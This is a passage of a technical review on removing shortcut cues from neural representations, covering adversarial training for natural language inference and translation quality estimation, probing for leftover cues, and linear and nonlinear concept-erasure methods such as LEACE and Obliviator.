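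In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) used up to 20 adversaries at once and averaged their losses. They then trained new linear classifiers on the frozen hypothesis vectors and reported the best one's accuracy, which was 66% after ordinary training, 62% after training with one adversary and 53% with 20. Always guessing the most common label gets about 34%, so the vectors still contained much of the cue, and non-linear classifiers recovered more of it.

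Those vectors had 2,048 numbers. For vectors with 256 numbers, a single adversary was enough to lower the figure from 65% to 44%. A larger vector can presumably hold the same cue in many forms, while one adversary penalises only the form it has learned to detect. Strengthening a single adversary removed more of the cue from the large vectors but sharply lowered task accuracy. With 20 adversaries, task accuracy held up even at the highest strength.

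Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, gave the adversary a list of cues to concentrate on. They searched the training hypotheses for short word patterns that usually come with one label. In SNLI, for example, 99.7% of the hypotheses that contain "tall human" are neutral. They also built an easy test set, in which every listed pattern in a hypothesis suggests the correct label, and a hard one, in which every listed pattern suggests a wrong label. The table gives accuracy on SNLI in percent.

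| Model and training | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, ordinary training | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| InferSent, items with strong patterns removed | 80.9 | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| InferSent, extra weight on items without patterns | 84.1 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| InferSent, adversary | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| InferSent, adversary and weights | 82.2 | 86.9 | 63.3 |
| InferSent, adversary and weights adjusted during training | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |
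| BERT, ordinary training | 90.5 | 98.2 | 71.2 |

The plain adversary narrowed the gap between easy and hard items from 38.3 to 32.6 points, but mostly because the model got more easy items wrong. Weighting the training items without an adversary gave better results on both sets.

The combination did best on hard items. Its adversary gives extra weight to items with patterns, and its task head gives extra weight to items without them. In the last InferSent version, these weights grow whenever the gap on development data is too wide. That version gained 8.4 points on hard items but lost 19.0 on easy ones. BERT with ordinary training beat it on both, so a better encoder helped more than any of these methods.

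On MultiNLI, the plain adversary raised hard accuracy only from 54.4% to 54.7%, and the full combination raised it to 58.8%. Liu and colleagues did not retrain a hypothesis-only classifier afterwards, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 62% and 53% above.

### Results on other inference datasets

If a model trained on SNLI stops using SNLI's cues, it should do better on datasets that don't share them. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* reports results on twelve other test sets. The hypothesis-only adversary raised accuracy on nine, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on one. Eight of the nine gains were under two points.

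Part of these gains may come from how the settings were chosen. Belinkov and colleagues tried 36 combinations and picked the best one for each target dataset using labelled items from that dataset. They did not select the baseline this way. The best of 36 similar models will often beat a single model by a point through luck alone. A developer without labelled target data also could not choose settings this way.

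One of the two drops in accuracy was 1.75 points on SNLI-hard, the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A model that has stopped relying on the hypothesis alone should gain most on these items. Stronger settings increased the drop to 4.2 points but raised accuracy from 25.6% to 36.6% on SICK, a dataset without noticeable hypothesis-only cues. Accuracy on SNLI-hard may have fallen because the items still contain cues, or because the adversary removed useful information about the hypothesis.

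Stacey and colleagues found the opposite on SNLI-hard. In significance tests over ten runs, accuracy rose by 1.1 points with one adversary, which was not statistically significant, and by a significant 1.6 points with 20. Averaged over SNLI and the same twelve test sets, accuracy rose by 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 with 20. But most of the 2.5-point gain comes from two datasets, FN+ and SPR, which researchers had converted into inference items from other kinds of annotation. On the other eleven, 20 adversaries raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points.

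Both groups trained InferSent on SNLI, so their baselines should score about the same. On SICK, however, one baseline scored 25.6% and the other 50.6%, and on SPR they scored 52.5% and 30.4%, respectively. These differences are larger than any gain from the adversaries on any dataset.

With 20 adversaries, accuracy on SNLI's own test set also rose, by 0.8 points. Removing a useful cue should lower that score. The adversaries may therefore have helped partly by reducing overfitting, which would not require removing the cue.

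### Fluency as a shortcut in quality estimation

A quality estimation model can ignore the source sentence, just as an inference model can ignore the premise. In *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) fine-tuned mBERT to predict editing effort on eight datasets. On five of them, a model given only the translation reached at least 90% of the full model's correlation with the true scores.

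Some cues were trivial. In the English–German data, which came from software manuals, 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and nearly three quarters of those needed little or no editing. Sun and colleagues also paired translations with random source sentences, set every true score to the worst value and reported correlations near zero. Pearson's r is undefined when the true scores are all the same, so it is unclear what those correlations measure.

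They then collected new data from Wikipedia, with a wider range of topics and direct ratings of quality. These data became part of Fomicheva and colleagues' MLQE-PE dataset. Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found the shortcut was still there.

The smaller XLM-R was fine-tuned on 7,000 sentence pairs for each language pair, then tested with and without the source sentence. Hiding the source raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.370 to 0.419 for English–German and lowered it from 0.425 to 0.375 for English–Chinese. The Romanian–English model needed both sentences, because its data include many fluent translations with a plainly wrong meaning, which nobody can detect without the source.

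Human raters made the same mistake. One of the researchers, a native German speaker, marked 145 of the 1,000 English–German test translations as fluent but wrong in meaning. The guidelines reserve scores above 70 for translations that keep the meaning, but more than half of the 145 scored higher, and their average was 81. A model that correctly gave such translations low scores would agree less with the human ratings.

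### An adversary and three alternatives

Behnke and colleagues compared four ways to weaken the shortcut. All four change only the training, so they don't make the finished model larger.

- **Adversary.** In alternate batches, XLM-R reads the translation alone, and a second regression head predicts the quality score. That head's gradient reaches the encoder reversed.
- **Focal loss.** A separate model first learns to predict scores from translations alone. Its error on each training item, rescaled to a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, then multiplies the main model's squared error as $w^\beta$. Items that the translation-only model predicts well therefore count for little.
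- **Second language pair.** An extra head learns to score Romanian–English translations, where the shortcut is weak.
- **Shuffled pairs.** An extra head learns to tell real translations from mismatched ones. The researchers took translated sentence pairs from WikiMatrix, a collection based on Wikipedia, and shuffled half of them.

The first number in each cell below is the correlation when the model sees both sentences, and the second is the correlation when it sees only the translation. A lower second number means the model relies less on the translation. All figures are averages of five runs.

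| Training | English–German rating | English–German editing effort | English–Chinese rating | English–Chinese editing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.370 / 0.419 | 0.473 / 0.456 | 0.425 / 0.375 | 0.334 / 0.310 |
| Adversary | 0.209 / −0.093 | 0.443 / 0.131 | 0.390 / 0.047 | 0.282 / 0.070 |
| Focal loss | 0.318 / 0.315 | 0.447 / 0.415 | 0.426 / 0.399 | 0.332 / 0.297 |
| Second language pair | 0.375 / 0.231 | 0.472 / 0.410 | 0.401 / 0.328 | 0.322 / 0.262 |
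| Shuffled pairs | 0.416 / −0.082 | 0.451 / 0.228 | 0.400 / 0.128 | 0.333 / 0.224 |

In all four columns, the adversary lowered the translation-only correlation the most, but it also lowered the correlation with both sentences as input, by 0.07 on average. Shuffled pairs lowered the translation-only correlation nearly as much in the rating columns and left the average correlation with both sentences unchanged. Their gain on English–German ratings, from 0.370 to 0.416, is only slightly larger than the spread between runs.

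Focal loss had little effect. It gives extra weight to items that the translation-only model predicts badly, but these may contain errors of meaning or just have unreliable ratings. For the shuffled-pair task, the researchers also tried subtler bad translations, in which XLM-R replaced 30% of the content words, but simple shuffling worked better.

Belinkov and colleagues had also tried shuffling, with much worse results. They paired some hypotheses with a random premise, kept the original label and reversed the gradient, which penalised the model for predicting that label. Accuracy on SNLI fell to 78.3%. The original label is sometimes still correct, because a neutral hypothesis often stays neutral with a random premise. But a translation paired with a random source is almost always bad, so Behnke and colleagues could simply train the model to recognise it as bad.

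### Why the adversary did more harm here

Behnke and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that each part of the input carries. In inference, the hypothesis alone should not determine the label, so an encoder can in principle discard everything in it that predicts the label. The fluency of a translation is real evidence of its quality, but the adversary penalises it along with the shortcut.

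The biased ratings could also explain the drop in correlation, since a better model could agree less with raters who miss errors of meaning. A later experiment suggests that this is not the main cause. In *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) repeated the four methods on all seven language pairs in the dataset. With the adversary, the average correlation fell from 0.615 to 0.496 for ratings and from 0.553 to 0.486 for editing effort. On the first of two test sets, the largest fall for ratings was in Romanian–English, from 0.847 to 0.624. The ordinarily trained model already used both sentences for that pair, so the adversary had little reliance on a shortcut to remove and mostly removed useful evidence.

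The choice of settings may have added to the damage. Behnke and colleagues list five settings for the adversary, all with a reversal strength of 1 or 0.5, far above the 0.01 that Avram and colleagues used against language. Results also depended on the size of the heads. On English–German ratings, the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.12 when each head had three separate layers instead of one. A weaker adversary might do less harm but also remove less of the shortcut.

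If a model has learned to compare the two sentences, it should do better on data where fluency is a poor guide. Behnke and colleagues tested this by applying their English–German and English–Chinese models to Romanian–English without further training. With shuffled pairs, the correlation with ratings rose from 0.376 to 0.560 for the English–German model and from 0.494 to 0.523 for the English–Chinese one. The correlation with editing effort rose from 0.347 to 0.354 and from 0.365 to 0.433, respectively. They report this test only for the shuffled-pair model, so it doesn't show whether the adversary helps on new language pairs.

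### Contrastive training with fluent errors

Huang and colleagues propose teaching the model to compare the source with its translation, without penalising its use of fluency. They take a human-corrected translation, delete or mask some of its words, and let a language model for the target language fill the gaps. The result is usually fluent but no longer matches the source. To make these errors realistic, they first train the language model on output from the translation system whose quality they want to estimate.

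For each source $q$, the model scores the correct translation $k^+$ and 20 altered ones $k_i^-$. An extra head learns to give the correct one the highest score $s$:

$$L_{CL} = -\log\frac{e^{s(q,k^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,k^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{20} e^{s(q,k_i^-)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, set to 0.3, controls how much the loss concentrates on the most convincing errors. (The paper prints the fraction without the minus sign and logarithm, but minimising the fraction alone would favour the altered translations.) The full loss adds a multiple of $L_{CL}$ to the usual squared error. The average correlation rose from 0.615 to 0.652 for ratings and from 0.553 to 0.584 for editing effort. The method needs a correct translation for every source sentence it trains on, which some quality estimation datasets lack.

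To measure the shortcut, Huang and colleagues sorted the test items by quality score and swapped the sources of neighbouring items. This gave every translation the wrong source, so a model that compares source and translation should give them all low scores, unrelated to the original ones. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions still correlated with the original scores.

| Training | English–German rating | English–German editing effort | English–Chinese rating | English–Chinese editing effort |
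|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.486 | 0.513 | 0.451 | 0.378 |
| Adversary | 0.261 | 0.507 | 0.401 | 0.298 |
| Focal loss | 0.432 | 0.375 | 0.435 | 0.352 |
| Second language pair | 0.167 | 0.352 | 0.406 | 0.275 |
| Shuffled pairs | −0.019 | 0.437 | 0.090 | 0.159 |
| Contrastive | 0.316 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.248 |

The adversary looks much less effective on this test. For English–German editing effort, it had cut the translation-only correlation from 0.456 to 0.131, but with wrong sources the correlation fell only from 0.513 to 0.507. For English–Chinese ratings, the translation-only correlation fell from 0.375 to 0.047, while the wrong-source correlation fell only from 0.451 to 0.401.

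The likely reason is that the adversary's batches contained translations without a source. The encoder could learn to omit information about quality when the source is missing and keep using the shortcut when it is present. InferSent cannot do this because it encodes the hypothesis the same way whether or not the classifier receives a premise.

The swap also leaves cues in the source intact. Each translation receives the source of an item with nearly the same score, so a model can still do well by predicting lower scores for long or complicated sentences, which tend to have worse translations. An adversary that receives only translations does not remove that cue. In another test, Huang and colleagues replaced every translation with its corrected version, so all of them were good. For English–German ratings, the ordinary model's predictions still correlated with the old scores about 84% as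 strongly as before, which suggests that it relied heavily on how complicated the sentences were.

The contrastive method's results are mixed. On English–Chinese ratings, accuracy on the first ordinary test set improved from 0.426 to 0.445, but the swapped-source correlation barely changed, at 0.448, so the improvement can't come from removing the shortcut. On English–German ratings, increasing the weight of the contrastive loss kept reducing reliance on the shortcut, but accuracy rose at first and then declined.

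### Tests of newer metrics

Most recent tests of whether metrics use the source were run on metrics that also take a reference, a human translation of the same sentence. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from another item.

| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
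|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

COMET's scores hardly changed when the source was wrong, but those of the two newer metrics changed substantially. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) reports a similar contrast. When the sources were randomly shuffled, COMET's scores still correlated at 0.979 or higher with its scores for the correct sources, while MetricX's correlation fell as low as 0.42.

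COMET can detect errors of meaning by comparing the translation with the reference, so its insensitivity to the source is not necessarily a fluency shortcut. An unrelated source is also easy to detect, so a metric could pass this test and still miss one wrong word in a fluent translation.

A different test measures how well a metric can do with the translation alone. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics, which deliberately lack information that a good metric needs. One is trained on human ratings but given neither the source nor a reference. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranks it against the metrics in a 2024 competition, where it placed between 6th and 16th depending on the method of comparison. A sentinel given only the source placed between 13th and 25th. A metric that relies on fluency can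 therefore still do well in standard evaluations, so developers have little reason to remove the shortcut unless they also test on mismatched or subtly wrong translations.

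## Checking whether the cue is gone

When gradient reversal works as intended, the adversary ends training no better than chance. But an adversary can fail for at least three other reasons, so its failure alone does not show that the cue is gone.

The adversary may be too weak to detect a cue that is still present. Suppose the encoder stores text length in two numbers that have the same sign for long texts and opposite signs for short ones, with all four combinations of signs equally common. A linear adversary trained with cross-entropy learns to output a probability of 0.5 for every text, but a classifier that can multiply the two numbers can distinguish long texts from short ones perfectly.

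Poor training settings can also keep a classifier at chance, and they may explain the weak language probe of Tanti and colleagues.

The adversary may also perform at chance because the encoder keeps changing how it represents the cue. Suppose the encoder stores the cue as +1 or −1 and swaps the signs whenever the adversary has learned them. The adversary's accuracy averages 50%, even though the cue is in the representation at every step. A new classifier can read the cue perfectly once the encoder stops changing.

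### Fresh classifiers after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much an adversary can miss. They deleted the emojis and user mentions from tweets, then trained small recurrent networks on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet's emojis had been positive or negative and predicting whether the tweet had mentioned another user.

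The cues to remove were the tweet author's race, gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over). The race labels came from an earlier model that used the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect and are unusually easy to predict from text. The gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 users. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 for evaluation, and every task and cue was balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

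The adversary had one hidden layer and a reversal strength of λ = 1. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. The adversary's accuracy had ended within 1 point of 50% in three set-ups and about 4 points away in the fourth, which combined mentions and race.

| Task and cue | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Fresh classifier on cue, no adversary | Fresh classifier on cue, with adversary |
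|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary cut the fresh classifier's lead over chance by 59% in the first row, but by only 16% for gender.

Overfitting does not explain the result. If the encoder had only memorised how to hide the cue in its training tweets, a fresh classifier should fail on those tweets. It still reached 58% to 64% accuracy on a subset of them that Elazar and Goldberg had held out from the classifier's training. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

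They then tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the range of the fresh classifier's accuracy for each kind of change, using the sentiment task for race and the mention task for gender and age. Where a classifier scored below 50%, the table gives the accuracy it would have if its answers were reversed, so 43% is counted as 57%.

| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
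| One, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| One, 500 to 8,000 hidden units | 56.2–58.1 | 55.4–58.9 | 54.3–60.2 |
| One, λ from 1.5 to 5 | 57.3–60.2 | 54.9–57.2 | 53.2–58.5 |
| Two to five adversaries | 54.8–57.4 | 54.1–56.4 | 55.7–58.8 |

No change worked best for all three cues, and none brought the fresh classifier down to 50% accuracy. With an adversary of 5,000 hidden units, the classifier predicted age slightly better than with no adversary. Its lowest accuracy on age, 53.2%, came with λ = 5, which also lowered task accuracy by 5.7 points. At λ = 5 the sentiment model never learned its task, and neither did a model with ten adversaries.

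The same held when race predicted sentiment in the training data, as a shortcut cue would. The fresh classifier reached 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Larger adversaries worked less well than the ordinary one, and the fresh classifier still reached 63.8% to 69.4%.

Rare words may explain part of the leak, because they appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to remove the cue they carry. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and looked for tweets at least nine of the ten fresh classifiers got right. The words in those tweets were rarer in training than the words in tweets that split the classifiers evenly.

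These were small networks from 2018, but later results are similar. Much of the hypothesis-only cue was still readable after Stacey and colleagues trained with 20 adversaries. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that its adversary got steadily worse during training, but a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered much of the information.

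### A testing procedure

A developer can check for a leftover cue in six steps.

1. Freeze the encoder and save every vector that the task head reads. Libovický and colleagues' adversary hid the language well in the average token vector but poorly in the opening token's vector.
2. Collect text that the encoder did not see in training. Use one part to train the probes, one to choose their settings and one for the final score. Keep related items, such as tweets by one author or translations of one sentence, in the same part.
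3. Balance the cue against the task label, or test within each label separately. Otherwise a probe can guess the cue from the label, which the representation is supposed to contain. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data in this way when race predicted sentiment.
4. Train probes of several families, with several settings and random seeds for each. Tune them to predict the cue instead of reusing the task head's settings.
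5. Pick the best probe on the second part of the data and report its accuracy on the third.
6. Compare the result with the share of the most common cue value, and with the best probe on a model fine-tuned without an adversary.

The fourth step matters because one family of probes can miss information that another finds. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained ten probes on each representation. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven were support vector machines (SVMs) that can draw curved boundaries. In one case the neural networks stayed at chance while an SVM reached about 80%. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM, so the information had been present but hard to learn.

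*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes, so that success reflects the representation and not the probe's own learning. Others prefer the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the representation. The second view is safer for checking whether a cue has been removed, because if a powerful probe can predict the cue on new text, the representation still contains information about it, however complex the probe is.

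The fifth step avoids the opposite error. On 1,000 balanced test items, a probe with no information has an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The best of ten such independent probes would average about 52.4%, so choosing the best probe by its accuracy on the test items makes a representation without the cue appear to contain it.

For the last step, it helps to express the result as the share of the original lead that remains:

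$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{majority}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{majority}}}$$

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, a classifier could still predict gender with 58.5% accuracy after gradient reversal. Although that looks low, it is 8.5 points above chance, compared with 10.1 points before, so 84% of the classifier's above-chance accuracy remained.

### Readable cues and used cues

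A probe can show that a cue is present, but not that the task head uses it. To check whether it does, a developer can edit the cue in the input, as Ravuru and Srivastava did to find shortcuts, and compare how much the edit changes the predictions before and after gradient reversal.

The edit can change length by adding or cutting sentences that have no bearing on the label, or change language by translating the text. Every edit also changes something besides the cue, so the test needs a control. If translating the test items changes 12% of the predictions and paraphrasing them in the same language changes 10%, most of the changes come from rewording rather than language. The direction of the changes also matters, since a shortcut should push predictions towards the label that went with the cue in training.

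The two kinds of test can give different results. If a probe can detect the cue but editing the cue doesn't change the predictions, the shortcut is probably not active. The shortcut could return if someone retrains the task head on other data, because the information is still available.

A model can also rely on a language cue that probes fail to detect. In the toy encoder for hotel reviews, no probe could distinguish English from Swahili, yet translating a review always changed the prediction.

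### Linear erasure

Another way to test whether a model depends on a cue is to delete the cue from the frozen vectors and measure the task again. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the cue and removes the direction $w$ that the classifier uses:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

It then trains another classifier on the result, removes that direction too, and repeats.

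LEACE, from 2023, needs only one step. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations and $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. Reading from the right, the formula centres the vector and rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The projection $P$ keeps only the part that varies with the cue. The formula then undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from the original vector.

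LEACE gives every value of the cue the same average representation, so no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Among linear maps (with a constant shift) that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least. Centring, which Libovický and colleagues tested, also makes the averages equal, but it requires the language of each input, whereas LEACE applies the same map to every input.

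The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe scores at chance on those data by construction, so that result is no evidence that the cue is gone. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear probes. If English texts sit at +1 and −1 and Swahili texts at +3 and −3, both languages average zero, but distance from zero separates them perfectly.

There is a less obvious gap when the cue matches the label. Suppose they match in 90% of items and each item has the following representation after erasure.

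| Label | Cue | Share of items | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | −0.2 |

Both cue groups average zero, so a logistic regression fitted to all the items gives the same prediction for each one. Among items with label 1, however, the value is 0.2 or 1.8 depending on the cue, so a logistic regression fitted to those items alone predicts the cue perfectly. He et al. found that cue information remained within labels in this way in all four image encoders they tested on photographs of faces. Their variant of LEACE instead makes the cue groups' averages equal within each label.

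*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* studies MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, two encoders that match images with captions and do much worse in languages such as Swahili and Telugu than in English. It uses erasure to test whether this happens because information about language crowds out meaning in the caption's vector. The erasure method, LEACE, lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at naming the language from over 99% to between 3% and 5%, slightly below chance. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images for which each encoder ranked the right caption first.

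| Encoder and languages | Original | After LEACE | After removing 12 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-2, six high-resource | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| MetaCLIP-2, five low-resource | 44.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| SigLIP-2, six high-resource | 63.3 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| SigLIP-2, five low-resource | 21.7 | 21.6 | 21.8 |

Deleting the linear trace of language changed retrieval by at most 1.1 points, close to the maximum of 0.5 from deleting random directions. The problem lay earlier in the network, where the encoder had already lost meaning that deletion at the output could not restore. When the researchers replaced the internal state of the caption's final token, three blocks before the output, with the state from the matching English caption, MetaCLIP-2's low-resource average rose from 44.1% to 73.4%.

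The same experiment shows how much the choice of eraser matters. After INLP removed 12 directions, the classifier's accuracy in identifying the language was still 96% for MetaCLIP-2 and 98% for SigLIP-2. Even after INLP removed 128 directions, accuracy was 47% and 50%.

### Nonlinear erasure

The researchers also trained a small neural network to rewrite the caption vectors, keeping them close to the originals while fooling a nonlinear language classifier that was periodically refreshed. A fresh classifier still identified the language 97.5% of the time for MetaCLIP-2 and 98.2% for SigLIP-2. For versions of the encoders further trained to align languages, the figures were 65.0% and 81.1%. Retrieval performance fell by 2.6 to 27.3 points. The adversarial eraser damaged the vectors without removing the language information, so the drop in retrieval performance does not show that retrieval needs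 that information.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the adversary with a direct measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For $n$ items it is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $K$ holds the similarity of each pair of representations and $L$ the similarity of their cues. The value is high when items with the same cue have similar representations. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the cue are independent, which rules out nonlinear probes as well.

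Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, a small network lowers the HSIC with the cue while keeping it high with the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. Then an eigenvalue calculation picks out the directions that carry the most useful information without bringing the cue back. In tests on English biographies and tweets, probe accuracy on gender or race fell close to the majority rate, while accuracy with the best earlier method stayed 8 to 14 points above that rate.

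How much erasing a cue harms the main task depends on how closely the cue matches the label. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of positive tweets written in African-American English, set the opposite share among negative tweets, and erased information about race without using sentiment labels.

| Share of positive tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy once race accuracy is 55% |
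|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 57.8 |

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this loss, if the test tweets have the same skew. If a sentiment classifier has accuracy $s$ and makes errors equally often in both dialects, then with an 80% match, guessing race from its output is right with probability $0.8s + 0.2(1-s)$. Keeping that at or below 55% requires $s \le 58.3\%$, and Obliviator's sentiment accuracy was 57.8%. No eraser could do much better, because hiding race completely in such data means hiding sentiment too. A developer who measures the leftover cue on skewed data will therefore remove too much.

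Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep more of the task with a simpler method. An encoder $e$ compresses the original vector $x$ into a code $z = e(x)$, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds $x$ from the code and the cue $c$:

$$L = \lVert x - d(z,c)\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{ind}}\,\text{HSIC}(z,c)$$

The decoder receives the cue separately, so the code can omit the cue without making reconstruction worse. Simai and colleagues compared the methods on BERT vectors of biographies from 28 professions. Always guessing "male" for these biographies is right 53.7% of the time.

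| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | over 99 | 80.5 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56 | about 74 |

Erasure still reduced accuracy with newer encoders. On vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, profession accuracy fell from 84.8% to 76.3% with the new method and to at most about 70% with Obliviator. Neither study tried to erase language information from a multilingual encoder.

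Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together would remove the cue and keep everything else. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of the cue. A shortcut breaks this assumption because the cue predicts the label. As dependence increased in a simulation, the method still removed the cue but lost more of the information that overlapped with it.

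They also tested their representations with other probes. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user and the cue was race, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, an SVM with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%. They also ran a permutation test, which compares the measured HSIC with its value after shuffling the cue labels. It detected no dependence on race in any of 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets, but it did in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000, where chance alone would produce about one.

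## Why removal fails or damages the task

Better settings can fix some failures of gradient reversal, such as a saturated gradient or a cue that a fresh classifier can still detect after training. Other failures come from the data or the training objective and would remain even with a perfect adversary. In quality estimation, for example, hiding fluency also hid real evidence of quality. Removal can also damage the task when some labels are more common in one language than in another, when the encoder aligns the wrong classes, or when the cue and the task are correlated.

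### Unequal label rates

Suppose 20% of English reviews and 60% of Swahili reviews are positive, and the encoder's representations are fully invariant across the two languages. The task head receives only the representation, so it must predict "positive" for the same share $p$ of reviews in both. A language's error rate is at least the gap between the share predicted positive and the share that are positive. The two error rates therefore satisfy

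$$e_{\text{English}} + e_{\text{Swahili}} \;\ge\; |p-0.2| + |0.6-p| \;\ge\; 0.4$$

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general version of the bound for two groups of people, where the right-hand side is the difference between the groups' positive rates. The bound holds for every encoder and task head, however much data they train on.

The errors can be in either language. In zero-shot transfer, the head learns from English labels, so it will predict about 20% positive and nearly all the errors will be in Swahili. A pooled score can hide the Swahili errors. If 90% of the test reviews are English, a 40% error rate in Swahili adds only 4 points to the overall error rate.

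Partial invariance weakens the bound. If the best possible language probe has accuracy $A$ on equal numbers of English and Swahili reviews, the shares predicted positive can differ by at most $2A-1$, so

$$e_{\text{English}} + e_{\text{Swahili}} \;\ge\; 0.4 - (2A-1)$$

If the task head makes no errors, a probe can identify the language with at least 70% accuracy by guessing "Swahili" for every positive review and "English" for every negative one. Those guesses are right for 60% of the Swahili reviews and 80% of the English ones. A developer who increases λ until the best probe falls to 50% therefore forces the model to make mistakes.

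Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a different bound for a source domain $S$ and a target domain $T$:

$$e_S + e_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

$Y$ stands for the labels, $Z$ for the representations, and $d_{JS}$ for the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes two classes, one correct label for each input, a head that receives only $Z$, and label distributions at least as far apart as the representations. It also holds if each domain has its own encoder. If the two domains have 20% and 60% positives and the representations are fully invariant, the theorem guarantees an error of at least only about 6 points, so the direct argument is much stronger in this case.

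In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues trained networks with gradient reversal on three sets of digit images. Accuracy on the target images peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. Digit frequencies differ across the three sets, which fits the theory, but an encoder that matched the wrong digits could produce the same decline.

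XNLI's labels are balanced in every language, so the bound is zero and cannot explain why Tanti and colleagues' inference scores fell. The bound could matter more for their tagging task, because languages without articles have fewer determiners.

Quality estimation has a similar problem. In Fomicheva and colleagues' data, the average ratings for English–German and Nepali–English differ by 46.1 points. An invariant model predicts the same average for both pairs, so its mean absolute errors on the raw ratings for the two pairs add up to at least 46.1 points. Pearson's r within each pair can still be high, because a constant shift doesn't change it.

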